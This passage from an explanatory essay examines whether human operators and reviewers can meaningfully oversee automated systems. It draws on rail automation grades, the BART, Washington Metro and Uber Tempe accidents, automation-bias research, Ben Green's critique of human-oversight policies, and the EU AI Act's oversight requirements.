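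Southern and the government promised that a second person would stay on the trains. RMT said there had already been "regular examples" of trains running without one, but gave no count. The regulator's principles allow such trips, so the promise was weaker than the old arrangement, under which a train didn't run without a guard. The union told a parliamentary inquiry that once guards lose their operational work, it is "only a matter of time" before they disappear. American firemen and elevator operators did disappear after losing theirs, though their cases don't prove that this always happens. RMT also said the Board's 2015 report predicted that companies would replace guards with cheaper staff and then reduce the number of trains carrying those staff.

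### Does the service run without them?

The two disputes suggest that a worker's power can be judged by whether the service still runs when she doesn't turn up. Southern's trains did not run without a guard, but they can run without the supervisors who replaced the guards, at least on the approved routes. Elevator service in Washington Heights also depended on the operators turning up until January 2004, when the MTA opened the other elevators without them.

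A job is easier to cut when the system can run without the person doing it. The employer learns on every sick day that it can manage without them, and a strike loses most of its force. New York's elevator operators could close the business district in 1945 because so many elevators needed them, whereas a walkout by the uptown attendants would hardly have delayed anyone. Southern's guards could still stop trains when their dispute began, but according to the RMT union, even this put little pressure on the train company, GTR, because the government paid it a fixed fee and bore the loss of fares.

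Attendants who fail the test are easier to remove, but not certain to go. The uptown attendants failed it for nearly twenty years and survived three attempts to remove them. They had to rely on neighbours, politicians and judges to protect their jobs, whereas guards could protect theirs by not turning up for work.

The test also measures bargaining power better than it measures control over the machine. Before 2004 an elevator without an operator stayed shut, but the operator may not have been able to do much when something went wrong inside it. Ben, on the imaginary train, fails the test because the train can run without him, yet he has an emergency stop. Anyone who uses the test should therefore also ask what the person can stop when she is there.

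People who defend these posts would say that the test leaves out most of what the staff are for. A man who has collapsed in an elevator can't use the talkback system, and a blind rider may need someone to guide her. These are good arguments, and they complicate what it means for a service to "run". If a wheelchair user needs help to board at an unstaffed station and the train arrives without a supervisor, it is no more use to her than a cancelled train. Sweeting's ruling about the elevators is based on similar reasoning. But a strict rule that no train leaves without a second person would cancel the train for everyone, including her, whenever that person was ill.

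This help, like Ada's work, doesn't require control of the machine, but it does require somebody who is reliably there. Evacuating a derailed train also takes proper safety training, so RMT's phrase "safety-critical" matters more than who closes the doors. The union's best reasons for keeping a second person would hold even if the driver closed the doors on every train.

But a train can't leave without a guard who works its doors, whereas it can leave without one who is only promised. If that was the real use of door control, a binding guarantee could have replaced it. RMT says four other train companies confirmed in 2016 that their new trains would always carry a second safety-critical person. Southern offered a rostered supervisor but kept the right to run the train without one.

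## What staff on automated trains can and cannot do

A Southern train that leaves without its supervisor still has a driver. On more automated railways, a computer drives and the only member of staff on board may be an attendant. What the attendant can do depends partly on which tasks are automated and partly on which ones the metro company chooses to leave to her.

### Who does what at each grade of automation

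Railway engineers rank lines by grade of automation (GoA), from GoA1, where a driver controls the train by hand, to GoA4, where trains can run with no staff on board. GoA0, below these, covers vehicles such as trams whose drivers keep their distance by eye. The table simplifies one in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024).

| Task | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
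|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart | System | System | System | System |
| Keeping to a safe speed | Driver, with some checks by the system | System | System | System |
| Accelerating and braking | Driver | Driver is responsible, but the system can do it | System | System |
| Watching for people and obstacles on the track | Driver | Driver | System | System |
| Working the doors and checking that it is safe to leave | Staff | Staff | Attendant or system | System |
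| Monitoring the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Handling fires, breakdowns and evacuations | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-room staff or both |
| Can the train run without staff on board? | No | No | No | Yes |

At GoA2 the driver typically starts the train, and the computer takes it to the next station while she watches the track. The blogger clondoner92 writes in *What is GoA?* (2026) that London's Victoria, Central, Northern and Jubilee lines work this way and that none of the city's lines runs at GoA4. At GoA3 nobody has to watch the track, so the attendant can leave the front of the train and walk around. She still has to handle emergencies, which Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* gives as one reason for having her on board.

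The difference between GoA3 and GoA4 matters most when a train breaks down between stations. An attendant trained to drive can try to bring it to a platform. Without an attendant, somebody has to get the passengers out first. The Office of Rail and Road then allows three ways to recover the empty train: a qualified employee drives it from a console on board, a controller drives it remotely, or another train moves it.

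The grades describe who is responsible for each task, which is not quite the same as what an employee can do. We can't tell from a GoA3 grade whether the attendant has a brake, or whether the train would proceed if she fell asleep.

### Docklands and "Attended GoA4"

London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987. An attendant rides with the passengers, closes the doors at each station and can drive the train by hand if the computer can't. She is much like Cora, who has a departure button and a driving desk.

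But the Office of Rail and Road notes that the designers also made the railway capable of running unattended. It counts as GoA3 because of how the company operates it. The attendant controls departures because the company has left the doors to her. If the company decided to use the spare capability, she could end up in Ada's position or be removed altogether.

Some metros already have attendants on trains that can run without them. Under the formal definitions of automation grades, an employee on board is there because the train can't operate without one. But researchers at Imperial College London, who studied staffing on automatic lines for the Community of Metros, a group of metro companies that compare their performance, found companies that put an attendant on every train of a GoA4 line for other reasons, such as customer service. They named this arrangement "Attended GoA4".

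The name "attendant" means that the service can run without her, but it doesn't specify what she can do. She might have a stop button, a driving console or no controls at all.

Whether an automated train has an operator on board can depend on more than its technology. Toronto's Scarborough line, which ran from 1985 to 2023, kept an operator on its trains, while Vancouver's SkyTrain used the same technology without one. In 1976, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, suggested that a transit agency might keep more crew than its trains require because union agreements and work rules protect the jobs, or because managers want somebody on board for emergencies and passengers' questions. Either reason could explain a choice like Toronto's.

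Other companies use attendants only when a line is new. After testing a line, metros may put staff on board to respond quickly if the service is unstable and to help passengers, according to Community of Metros' *Research*. Delhi's metro began automated service with attendants and later withdrew them. Temporary attendants suit worries that experience can remove, such as doubts about new software.

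### BART's operators and the Fremont overrun

BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, opened in September 1972 with a reputation as the most automated in the country. Equipment on each train controlled its speed, doors and station stops (Turner, 1978, *Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control*). BART still put an operator in the front cab, mainly to monitor the equipment and step in when it failed.

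In tests before BART opened, its equipment sometimes failed to detect a train on the track, so the computer could have sent another train into the back of it at speed. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Final Opinion* (1974), the commission therefore required BART on August 31, 1972 to have a trained operator at the controls of every train, and supervisors at key stations as a backup.

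The supervisors kept trains two stations apart because trains had been known to run through stations where the computer should have stopped them. On a line with stations A, B and C, the supervisor at A held a train until his colleague at C reported that the train ahead had left, as the California Public Utilities Commission (1980) later described. Because a supervisor could hold the train and had a colleague to tell him when to release it, he had close to real authority over that one decision.

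On October 2, three weeks after the opening, a faulty crystal oscillator in a train's control equipment gave it the wrong speed command as it approached Fremont, at the end of the line. The train ran past the station and into a sandpile that BART had installed for such an event, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Each speed had a six-digit code. In Turner's list, the codes for 27 and 70 miles per hour are 100101 and 100111, so an error in one digit could turn a slow command into a fast one.

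The regulator's condition was already in force, so a trained operator was on that train. Operators had a stop button, which gave them what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but their epistemic access was poor because the equipment gave them little help in deciding when to press it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, BART's original console displayed the train's actual speed but not the speed the computer had ordered. The operator had to know the line well enough to recognize that fifty miles per hour, normal on open track, was alarming just outside the last station.

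In April 1973 the commission ordered BART to change the programmed speeds on the approach to Fremont and put up speed signs beside the track. Operators had to stop any train that exceeded a posted speed, and someone had to test the stop button each time a train entered service. The 1972 condition had put a trained person at the controls, and the new order gave that person a separate source of information, a clear rule for acting on it and a button more likely to work.

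*Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973), the federal National Transportation Safety Board's study of the Fremont accident, recommended giving up the "fail-safe" concept, under which engineers design equipment so that any failure leaves the train in a safe state. It called for transit agencies to manage safety systematically instead.

The fault at Fremont recurred. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Fifth Interim Opinion* (1976) reports that false speed codes could still reach trains at three of BART's four terminals, and that one had made a train at Fremont accelerate towards the end of the track. BART had not found a fix, so a train could leave the track unless its operator was constantly alert.

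The commission made BART remove the speed codes at those three terminals, rather than just telling operators to pay more attention. Trains now stopped before reaching the platform, and the operator had to drive them in slowly by hand. In Baum and Laux's terms, the commission replaced a switch with a gate. If the operator wasn't paying attention, the train would now stay stopped outside the station, whereas before it might have run off the end of the track.

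BART's staff made mistakes too. In August 1974, engineers tested the system with 36 trains, and four potentially unsafe situations arose, all because staff hadn't followed the operating rules. By then a central computer had taken over the station supervisors' job of keeping trains apart. It kept a record of each train's last known position, even if the track equipment stopped detecting the train. When the computer and its backup both failed, as they did several times a year, every train stopped at the next station and waited.

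The operator couldn't do much to keep the service moving at such times. To take over, she had to stop the train, and she could then drive at only half the speed allowed under automatic control. The Office of Technology Assessment saw no technical reason for this. On the PATCO line between Philadelphia and its New Jersey suburbs, operators could drive at full speed, and each had to drive one trip a day by hand to keep up their skills. A BART operator who took over delayed her own train and those behind it, so she had a reason to hesitate when she wasn't sure something was wrong.

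Operators also had to watch for people on the track, because the computer that drove the train couldn't. In 1992 Engracia Porter fainted and fell in front of a BART train at San Leandro. She lost a leg and became quadriplegic. A jury found that the operator's inattention had caused Porter's injuries, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (1997).

### What a second person could add

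In January 1979 a fire broke out in the Transbay Tube, BART's tunnel under San Francisco Bay. The California Public Utilities Commission (1979) let trains return in April on the condition that each had a second employee on board who was trained in "lifesaving, evacuation and other emergency procedures". The order required training as well as presence, but it didn't give the second employee any control over the driving.

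By July BART wanted to drop the post outside rush hours. It sent the commission an analysis of what the second attendant could do in the tube and in another long tunnel, under the Berkeley Hills. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Twelfth Interim Opinion* (1979) summarizes its findings:

| Task | BART's estimate of the benefit |
|---|---|
| First aid | Help one to five minutes sooner, with a heart attack in either tunnel about every 16 months |
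| Repairs | One ten-minute delay fewer each week, if the attendant was also a technician |
| Putting out fires | Little, because nobody could be expected to crawl under a burning train in thick smoke |
| Instructing passengers at the back if the loudspeakers fail | Up to 15 minutes saved on a crowded train |
| Opening doors that fail | Little in the tube, because passengers in a drill opened them quickly once told to |
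| Directing an evacuation of 1,500 people from the tube | Everyone out of the damaged bore in about 16 minutes, down from 20 |

BART expected a new emergency phone system and painted arrows to provide most of these benefits in the tube. It estimated that adding a second attendant would cost $331,000 a year for rush-hour trains through the tube, and a total of about $4 million for all trains on a busier future timetable.

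BART had an interest in a low estimate, and the commission noted that the analysis assumed passengers would behave in an orderly way. The commissioners still agreed that the extra safety on lightly loaded trains didn't justify the cost. They kept the second attendant on rush-hour trains in the busier direction, through both tunnels, and refused to let phones and arrows replace the attendant. They saw the attendant only as a way to reduce the danger from the highly flammable materials in the cars' seats and walls, and said the post must continue until BART had replaced those materials.

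Most of the useful tasks on BART's list involve passengers rather than machinery. When a BART train derailed and caught fire near Orinda decades later, the operator reported the fire at 9:05 a.m. and walked through the train to get people off. Control centre staff could have called the fire brigade, but walking through the cars required someone on board. Police and firefighters helped, and by 9:23 the control centre had heard that all 100 to 150 passengers were safe, according to Trains' *BART train briefly headed on to wrong track prior to derailment*.

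AIRTRANS, a driverless system at Dallas/Fort Worth airport, ran trains with no staff on board, and they sometimes stopped between stations for harmless reasons. Some nervous passengers got out and walked along the track, which shut the system down until staff had put them back on a train or led them to a station. Even an attendant with no controls might have prevented this by telling passengers to stay on the train.

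The Office of Technology Assessment found a widespread view in the industry that a fully automatic train with no operator was not viable, because somebody had to take charge in an emergency. Managers also thought that passengers felt safer from crime with an employee on board, though some expected fears of automation to fade if the trains were reliable. These were the opinions of people who ran transit systems, and nobody had studied passengers' views of automation at the time. Within ten years, Vancouver was running fully automatic trains with no operator.

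### Fewer people on the train, more in the workshop

A metro that takes staff off its trains doesn't save all their wages. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the number of employees per car in the mid-1970s on six systems with different levels of automation:

| System | Crew on each train | Operating staff per car | Maintenance staff per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
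| Chicago | 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Boston | 2 or 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| PATCO | 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| BART | 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIRTRANS | 0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The more automated systems had fewer people to run the trains, but some needed more people to repair them. By the report's estimate, automation eliminated the need for about 315 conductors at BART but required about 200 extra maintenance workers. Because skilled repair staff earned more than conductors, the net saving was equivalent to about 75 jobs, or 4% of the payroll.

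The comparison is weak evidence of how automation would affect any one railway. BART was new and its equipment kept failing, AIRTRANS was a small airport shuttle, and New York had more than 6,000 cars, some presumably quite old. The figures also leave out station staff, who may take over some of an attendant's work. AIRTRANS, for example, employed 36 people to help passengers find their way around the airport.

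Comparing the safety of attended and unattended lines is just as difficult. An unattended line needs equipment to detect obstacles and trapped passengers, and it often has barriers along the platform edge. Glasgow's subway, for example, installed barriers, new trains and a new control centre in an upgrade meant to allow unattended running. If accidents fell after such a change, the barriers might be the reason, and we wouldn't know whether an attendant would have made the line safer still. The fairest comparison would be of one line before and after its attendants left, with the same trains, platforms and timetable.

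### Authority moves to the control room

When no staff are on the train, someone elsewhere must make the decisions that the computer can't. The Office of Rail and Road's guidance for unattended lines assigns many of these decisions to controllers or other authorized staff. If something keeps blocking a door, the system raises an alarm and the doors stay open. Before the train can leave, an authorized person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue. Similar rules apply after a train detects an obstacle, or when there is a fire near the line ahead.

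The guidance also limits what staff can do. While a door is obstructed, neither the computer nor a person should be able to move the train. Passengers can stop the train with an emergency alarm if any part of it is still at the platform. Once the train has left the station, the alarm only alerts the controllers, who direct the train to the next suitable stopping place. The controllers automatically see the relevant camera pictures and can talk to the passengers.

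A controller can see much more of the railway than an attendant can, but has many trains to look after. In 1976 BART's trains were failing about once an hour. For more than half of a seven-week survey, one supervisor and one controller were handling all the trains. The commission found that one controller couldn't deal with several faulty trains and normal traffic at once, and ordered BART to have at least two controllers and a supervisor on duty through the day.

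Controllers also depend on someone else to reach the train. BART estimated in 1979 that two or three trains a day had to wait about ten minutes for a roving technician. Ten minutes is tolerable for a stuck door but not for a fire, so an unattended line needs an evacuation plan that works before help arrives. The Office of Rail and Road says the plan must be at least as effective as having staff on board.

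In April 1980 a freight train derailed and caught fire beside BART's tracks in Hayward. The local police asked BART's control room to keep trains away. Three minutes later, the control room told the operator of a train carrying passengers to drive to the fire and report what was happening (NTSB, 1980). The operator judged the area unsafe, drove clear of it and warned the control room not to send any more trains. The operator made a better decision than the controllers, who had the police's warning and could have held the train.

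Sixteen years later, an operator in Washington, D.C., had less freedom to use his judgement. For most of the Washington Metro's history, controllers had let operators drive by hand in bad weather. In November 1995, managers worried about damaged wheels put a stop to this. Controllers could now authorize manual driving only in an emergency, and operators also lost their regular practice at it.

On the snowy evening of January 6, 1996, trains began to slide past station platforms. NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) describes how one controller asked his superintendent several times to let operators drive by hand. The controller said the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent didn't remember the requests, but told investigators he would have refused them because of his own instructions.

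Train T-111 overshot the platform at Rockville by one car. This made it miss a signal that would have limited its speed to 59 miles per hour, so the computer set the limit at 75. The operator reported the high limit, and a controller told him to stay in automatic mode. About a minute later he reported that the train was actually doing 75. The controller acknowledged the message and then asked whether the train was slowing down. The operator read out "35/35", but the train was still going faster than 50. It slid through Shady Grove, the last station, and hit a parked train. The operator died, and his two passengers were unhurt.

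The controller later said he hadn't felt the situation was an emergency in which he could overrule the system and "put my job on the line". Neither man knew the train could no longer stop in the distance it had left. Investigators blamed managers, among other things, for not letting staff use their own experience and judgement. The new policy may not even have protected the wheels. The metro recorded 82 flat spots on wheels in the six weeks before the change and 92 in the six weeks after. Trains overran platforms 14 times in the 17 days before the change and 9 times on the first day after it, though the weather and other conditions may have contributed.

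At Shady Grove, authority had passed from the operator to the control room, and from there to managers who had decided weeks earlier what everyone should do in the snow. On paper, the operator still had to stop the train if anyone, of whatever rank, gave an instruction that would endanger passengers. The metro reissued this rule after the accident.

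## Whether a person with the power to intervene can use it

The operator who died at Shady Grove had a working brake but had been told to leave the computer in control. Other people with the power to stop a machine have used it too late or not at all, even without such an instruction.

### The job that automation leaves over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. An engineer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

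Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

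Taking over is hard because skill fades without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a plant with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must act within seconds doesn't have that time.

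Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never gets bored or out of practice. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than she does, but she has to judge whether those decisions are right, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The operator can't check the decisions as fast as the computer makes them, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

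Companies can reduce some of these problems by having operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, much as PATCO's train operators drove one trip a day, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge says that if a failure can become dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if engineers can't provide one and the possible damage is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the profession's own remedies, including training and written procedures, can also add to the problem they are supposed to solve.

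Bainbridge expected people to stay in these jobs anyway, partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". If she was right, public demand helps keep people in jobs they can't do well.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's bad advice. Researchers can easily study errors of commission by showing people a wrong answer on a screen.

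*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, using an AI system that sometimes gave wrong advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public (143 cases) and 3.9% among the cadets (20 cases). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These rates are fairly low, but the experiment measured only errors of commission, not errors of omission, such as a train operator failing to act when the computer misses a hazard.

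The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The extra effort in such a task is small compared with the trouble an operator can get into for delaying a train.

A machine's output can influence people who believe they are deciding for themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw a risk score before deciding. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because participants anchored on the number. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

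Professionals may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Many of these workers probably had little reason to check the machine's advice. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. But a short experiment can't reproduce the boredom of an employee who has seen the machine get a thousand cases right.

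### Fort Totten, 2009

On the afternoon of June 22, 2009, Washington Metro's train 112 was following train 214 towards Fort Totten station. A computer was driving train 112, as Metro required during rush hour. The train's operator had finished her training in February.

The computer kept trains apart by means of electrical circuits in the track that detected when a train was on them. For five days, one circuit near Fort Totten had failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. Train 214 stopped entirely within that circuit, and the system no longer registered that it was there. The NTSB reconstructed what happened to the train behind:

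| Time | Train 112 |
|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | The computer, which can still detect train 214, orders a stop |
| About 4:57:03 | The train comes to rest, and the operator tells passengers that there is a train ahead and they will move shortly |
| 4:57:20 | The computer has lost train 214 and orders 55 mph, so the train starts to accelerate |
| Shortly before 4:58:08 | The train hits train 214 at about 49 mph |

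The collision killed the operator and eight passengers. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed.

A curve and a fence had hidden train 214 from her. Using two similar trains, investigators found that she would have had a partial view of it from about 1,180 feet away and a full view, including its red lights, from only 470 feet. Their braking simulations showed that she would still have struck the train at about 24 mph if she had hit the button the moment she had a full view, and at about 44 mph if she had taken three seconds to react. The NTSB concluded that once train 214 was in full view, she did not have enough time to avoid the collision.

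The partial view gave her more time, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that her train was already travelling at 55 mph, or 80.7 feet per second. The simulated impact at 24 mph implies that the emergency brake slowed the train by about 5.6 feet per second every second. The distance needed to stop from 55 mph is then

80.7² ÷ (2 × 5.6) ≈ 580 feet.

That leaves 600 feet of the 1,180, which the train would cover in about seven seconds. So an operator who treated the first sight of a train as an emergency could have stopped in time. But operators on a busy line often see a train ahead, and this operator had just told her passengers to expect one. She had no reason to brake until she could tell that the train ahead was stopped and that the computer wasn't slowing hers.

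Controllers couldn't help her either. Their system produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, and the alarms from the faulty circuit cancelled themselves. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the danger.

The operator of train 214 distrusted the computer and was driving by hand, against the rules. Metro managers had already taken him out of service three times in August 2008 for stopping by hand at stations, which he did because he doubted that the computer would position his train properly. He was right that the system was unreliable, but he had no way of knowing about the faulty circuit at Fort Totten. He entered it at about 25 mph, although the computer would have allowed 45, and the lower speed made his train more likely to stop inside it. The NTSB adds that congestion could have slowed an automatic train in the same way.

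### Tempe, 2018

In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A computer was driving. The operator in the driver's seat had a steering wheel, a brake and three weeks of training, and her phone was streaming a television show near the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB had data from the car and video of the operator:

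| Seconds before impact | The computer | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Reclassifies her several times, as "other", a vehicle or a bicycle, and discards her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
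| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but, by design, suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car's first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody can react that fast, so an operator who waited for the alert could not have prevented the crash.

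An operator who was watching the road probably could have avoided hitting Herzberg. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from her, and an attentive driver would normally have seen her from there. According to the NTSB, full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Measured from when the computer first detected her, the limit was 3.5 seconds.

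The NTSB's estimate that the operator had two to four seconds to react is more realistic than a police test that suggested she had far longer. In the test, an officer driving towards the site at 5 mph could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* objects that a car travelling at 44 mph is almost ten seconds from impact at that distance, and Herzberg would not yet have reached the spot where the stand-in stood. Two to four seconds is enough for someone who is already watching, with her hands near the wheel as Uber required, but it is much less than the 10 seconds that drivers typically needed to regain basic control in the research Wagner cites.

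But few people could stay that attentive for a whole shift. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when it rarely fails.

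Uber had made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cabin cameras, although in less than a year the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

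When Uber resumed testing that December, it left Volvo's braking system on and put two people in each car. A camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

### No power, or power that nobody can use

If Ada sits at a console that doesn't work, she has no power over the train. The operator at Fort Totten had a working brake but too little warning to use it. BART's operators had a similar problem at Fremont.

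One way to tell whether someone can use a power to intervene is to imagine an alert, well-trained person in the same seat, with only the information the job provides. At Fort Totten, that person would probably still have hit the train, so a better operator would not have solved the problem. The metro needed to find and fix its faulty circuits.

An alert operator could have stopped the car in Tempe on the night of the crash, but we can't expect one person to stay alert through months of uneventful shifts. Uber's second employee and attention camera made it more likely that somebody would be watching, whereas better brakes for the operator would have made no difference.

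### Who took the blame

When an operator becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the blame she takes protects the technology and the organization behind it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, but said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency had contributed. It also listed as factors Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber could not produce records showing whether or when it had checked operators' phone use.

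Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had already lost her job when Uber closed its Arizona operation and cut about 300 jobs, including those of other backup drivers, according to KQED.

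Elish's term only partly fits her. She had the controls, the training and a clear view of the road, and she broke a rule she knew. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But Uber's managers and engineers, none of whom was convicted, decided the car would depend on one person's attention, and they had known for months that some operators used their phones.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

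Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that laws can create the same problem on a larger scale. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

His first premise is that all these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. The documents appeal to values such as human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects them. Those that discuss the evidence usually express doubts.

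The second premise is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. A ban on "solely" automated decisions achieves little, because an agency can comply by having somebody approve whatever the machine produces. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, rejecting good advice and following bad advice. London police officers, for example, believed facial-recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were.

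Green says that requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this, because the usual ways of helping the overseer don't work well. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes one of the experiments behind the claim about explanations, in which they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

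Green concludes that oversight rules lend legitimacy to flawed systems. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

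The rules also make it easier to blame junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's conclusion also depends on the assumption that officials would examine these systems more closely if they couldn't point to a human reviewer. His cases show courts and agencies treating the reviewer as reassurance, but not what they would have done without one. They might have banned the risk score, or used it with no human check. Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it, which would avoid both outcomes.

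### When a human check helps

Some evidence is more favorable to human reviewers. Green cites a study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports a benefit from explanations, though fairer decisions aren't necessarily more accurate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two studies of people working with an AI that is usually right, concludes that giving them useful help is difficult.

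The best evidence on whether a person and a machine do better together is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but it tended to do better than either when the person alone did better than the AI. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

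This pattern makes sense if we count the good answers that a reviewer spoils as well as the errors she catches. Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no, and the machine is wrong in a share p of cases. The reviewer reverses a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. She improves accuracy only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f.

A reviewer who catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly reverses a tenth of its correct answers would raise accuracy from 80% to 82%, but with a better machine she would lower it from 95% to 88%. A rule that requires her approval could therefore start out useful and become harmful as the machine improves, unless she gets better at knowing when to accept its answers.

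Accuracy is the wrong measure when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If an attendant stops a train needlessly, the passengers lose a few minutes, but failing to stop it in an emergency could be much worse. The attendant may therefore be worth having even if most of the stops are mistakes. A judge's mistaken intervention can do more harm, because wrongly overriding a recommendation to release a defendant keeps someone in jail.

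## What AI laws require of the human in the loop

Seven of the 41 policies that Green examined called for "meaningful" human involvement. Several newer laws define the phrase, usually as involvement by someone who understands the machine's output and has the authority to change it. But hardly any of these laws guarantee that person enough time or protect her from a manager who dislikes her decisions. Some stop applying once a company can show that a human took part.

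### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. It gives separate duties to the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, though people can know about the bias and still give in to it. All these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

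The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it has become dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months.

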